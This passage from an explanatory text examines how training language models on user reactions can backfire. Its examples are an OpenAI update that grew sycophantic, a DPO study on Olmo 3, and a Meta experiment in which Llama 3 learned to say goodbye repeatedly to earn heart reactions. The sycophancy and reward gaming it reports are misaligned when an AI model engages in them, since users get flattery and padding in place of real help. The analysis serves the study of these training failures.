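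The case shows that a large supply of cheap labels can have a consistent bias, which more labels from the same users would not remove. Measuring how much of the sycophancy came from rewarding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would require training the same update without that reward, and OpenAI describes no such test.

The case also does not show that comparisons would have been safer, since people who enjoy agreement may choose the agreeable answer in a comparison too. OpenAI's usual A/B tests include side-by-side comparisons as well as thumbs, and users seemed to like this update in those tests. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

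Paired data can also increase sycophancy when users provide none of the labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled after DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning. It also reports a lower rate after training on only the GPT-judged pairs than after training on only the pairs from large and small models, so the source of the labels affected the rate even though the format was the same.

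### Love reactions at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar signal at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a response with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han and colleagues trained a classifier on a million responses to predict whether a response would receive one. They used its output as a reward alongside two reward models fitted to expert comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and varied only the weight of the Love reward.

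Only about 0.1% of responses receive a Love reaction, so the researchers raised the share of positive examples to 10% for training. This inflates the predicted probabilities (a prediction of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%) but need not change which responses score highest. A more serious problem is that every response without a Love reaction counts as a negative example. Most users don't react to answers they like, so a correct, concise answer about bread would usually be labeled negative and count as evidence against concise answers.

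The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested them on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version:

| Weight on the Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million responses. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from 0.7% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may write many.

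Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with the highest weight on the Love reward learned to exploit this and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user's message was unclear. Both models trained on this reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

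Average length rose by 1% with the smaller weight and fell by 2% with the larger one. Han and colleagues had checked beforehand that the classifier's scores were only weakly related to length, but they had not corrected for farewells. They suggest that future work use the Love reward only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a goodbye would earn a reward only where it is a sensible reply.
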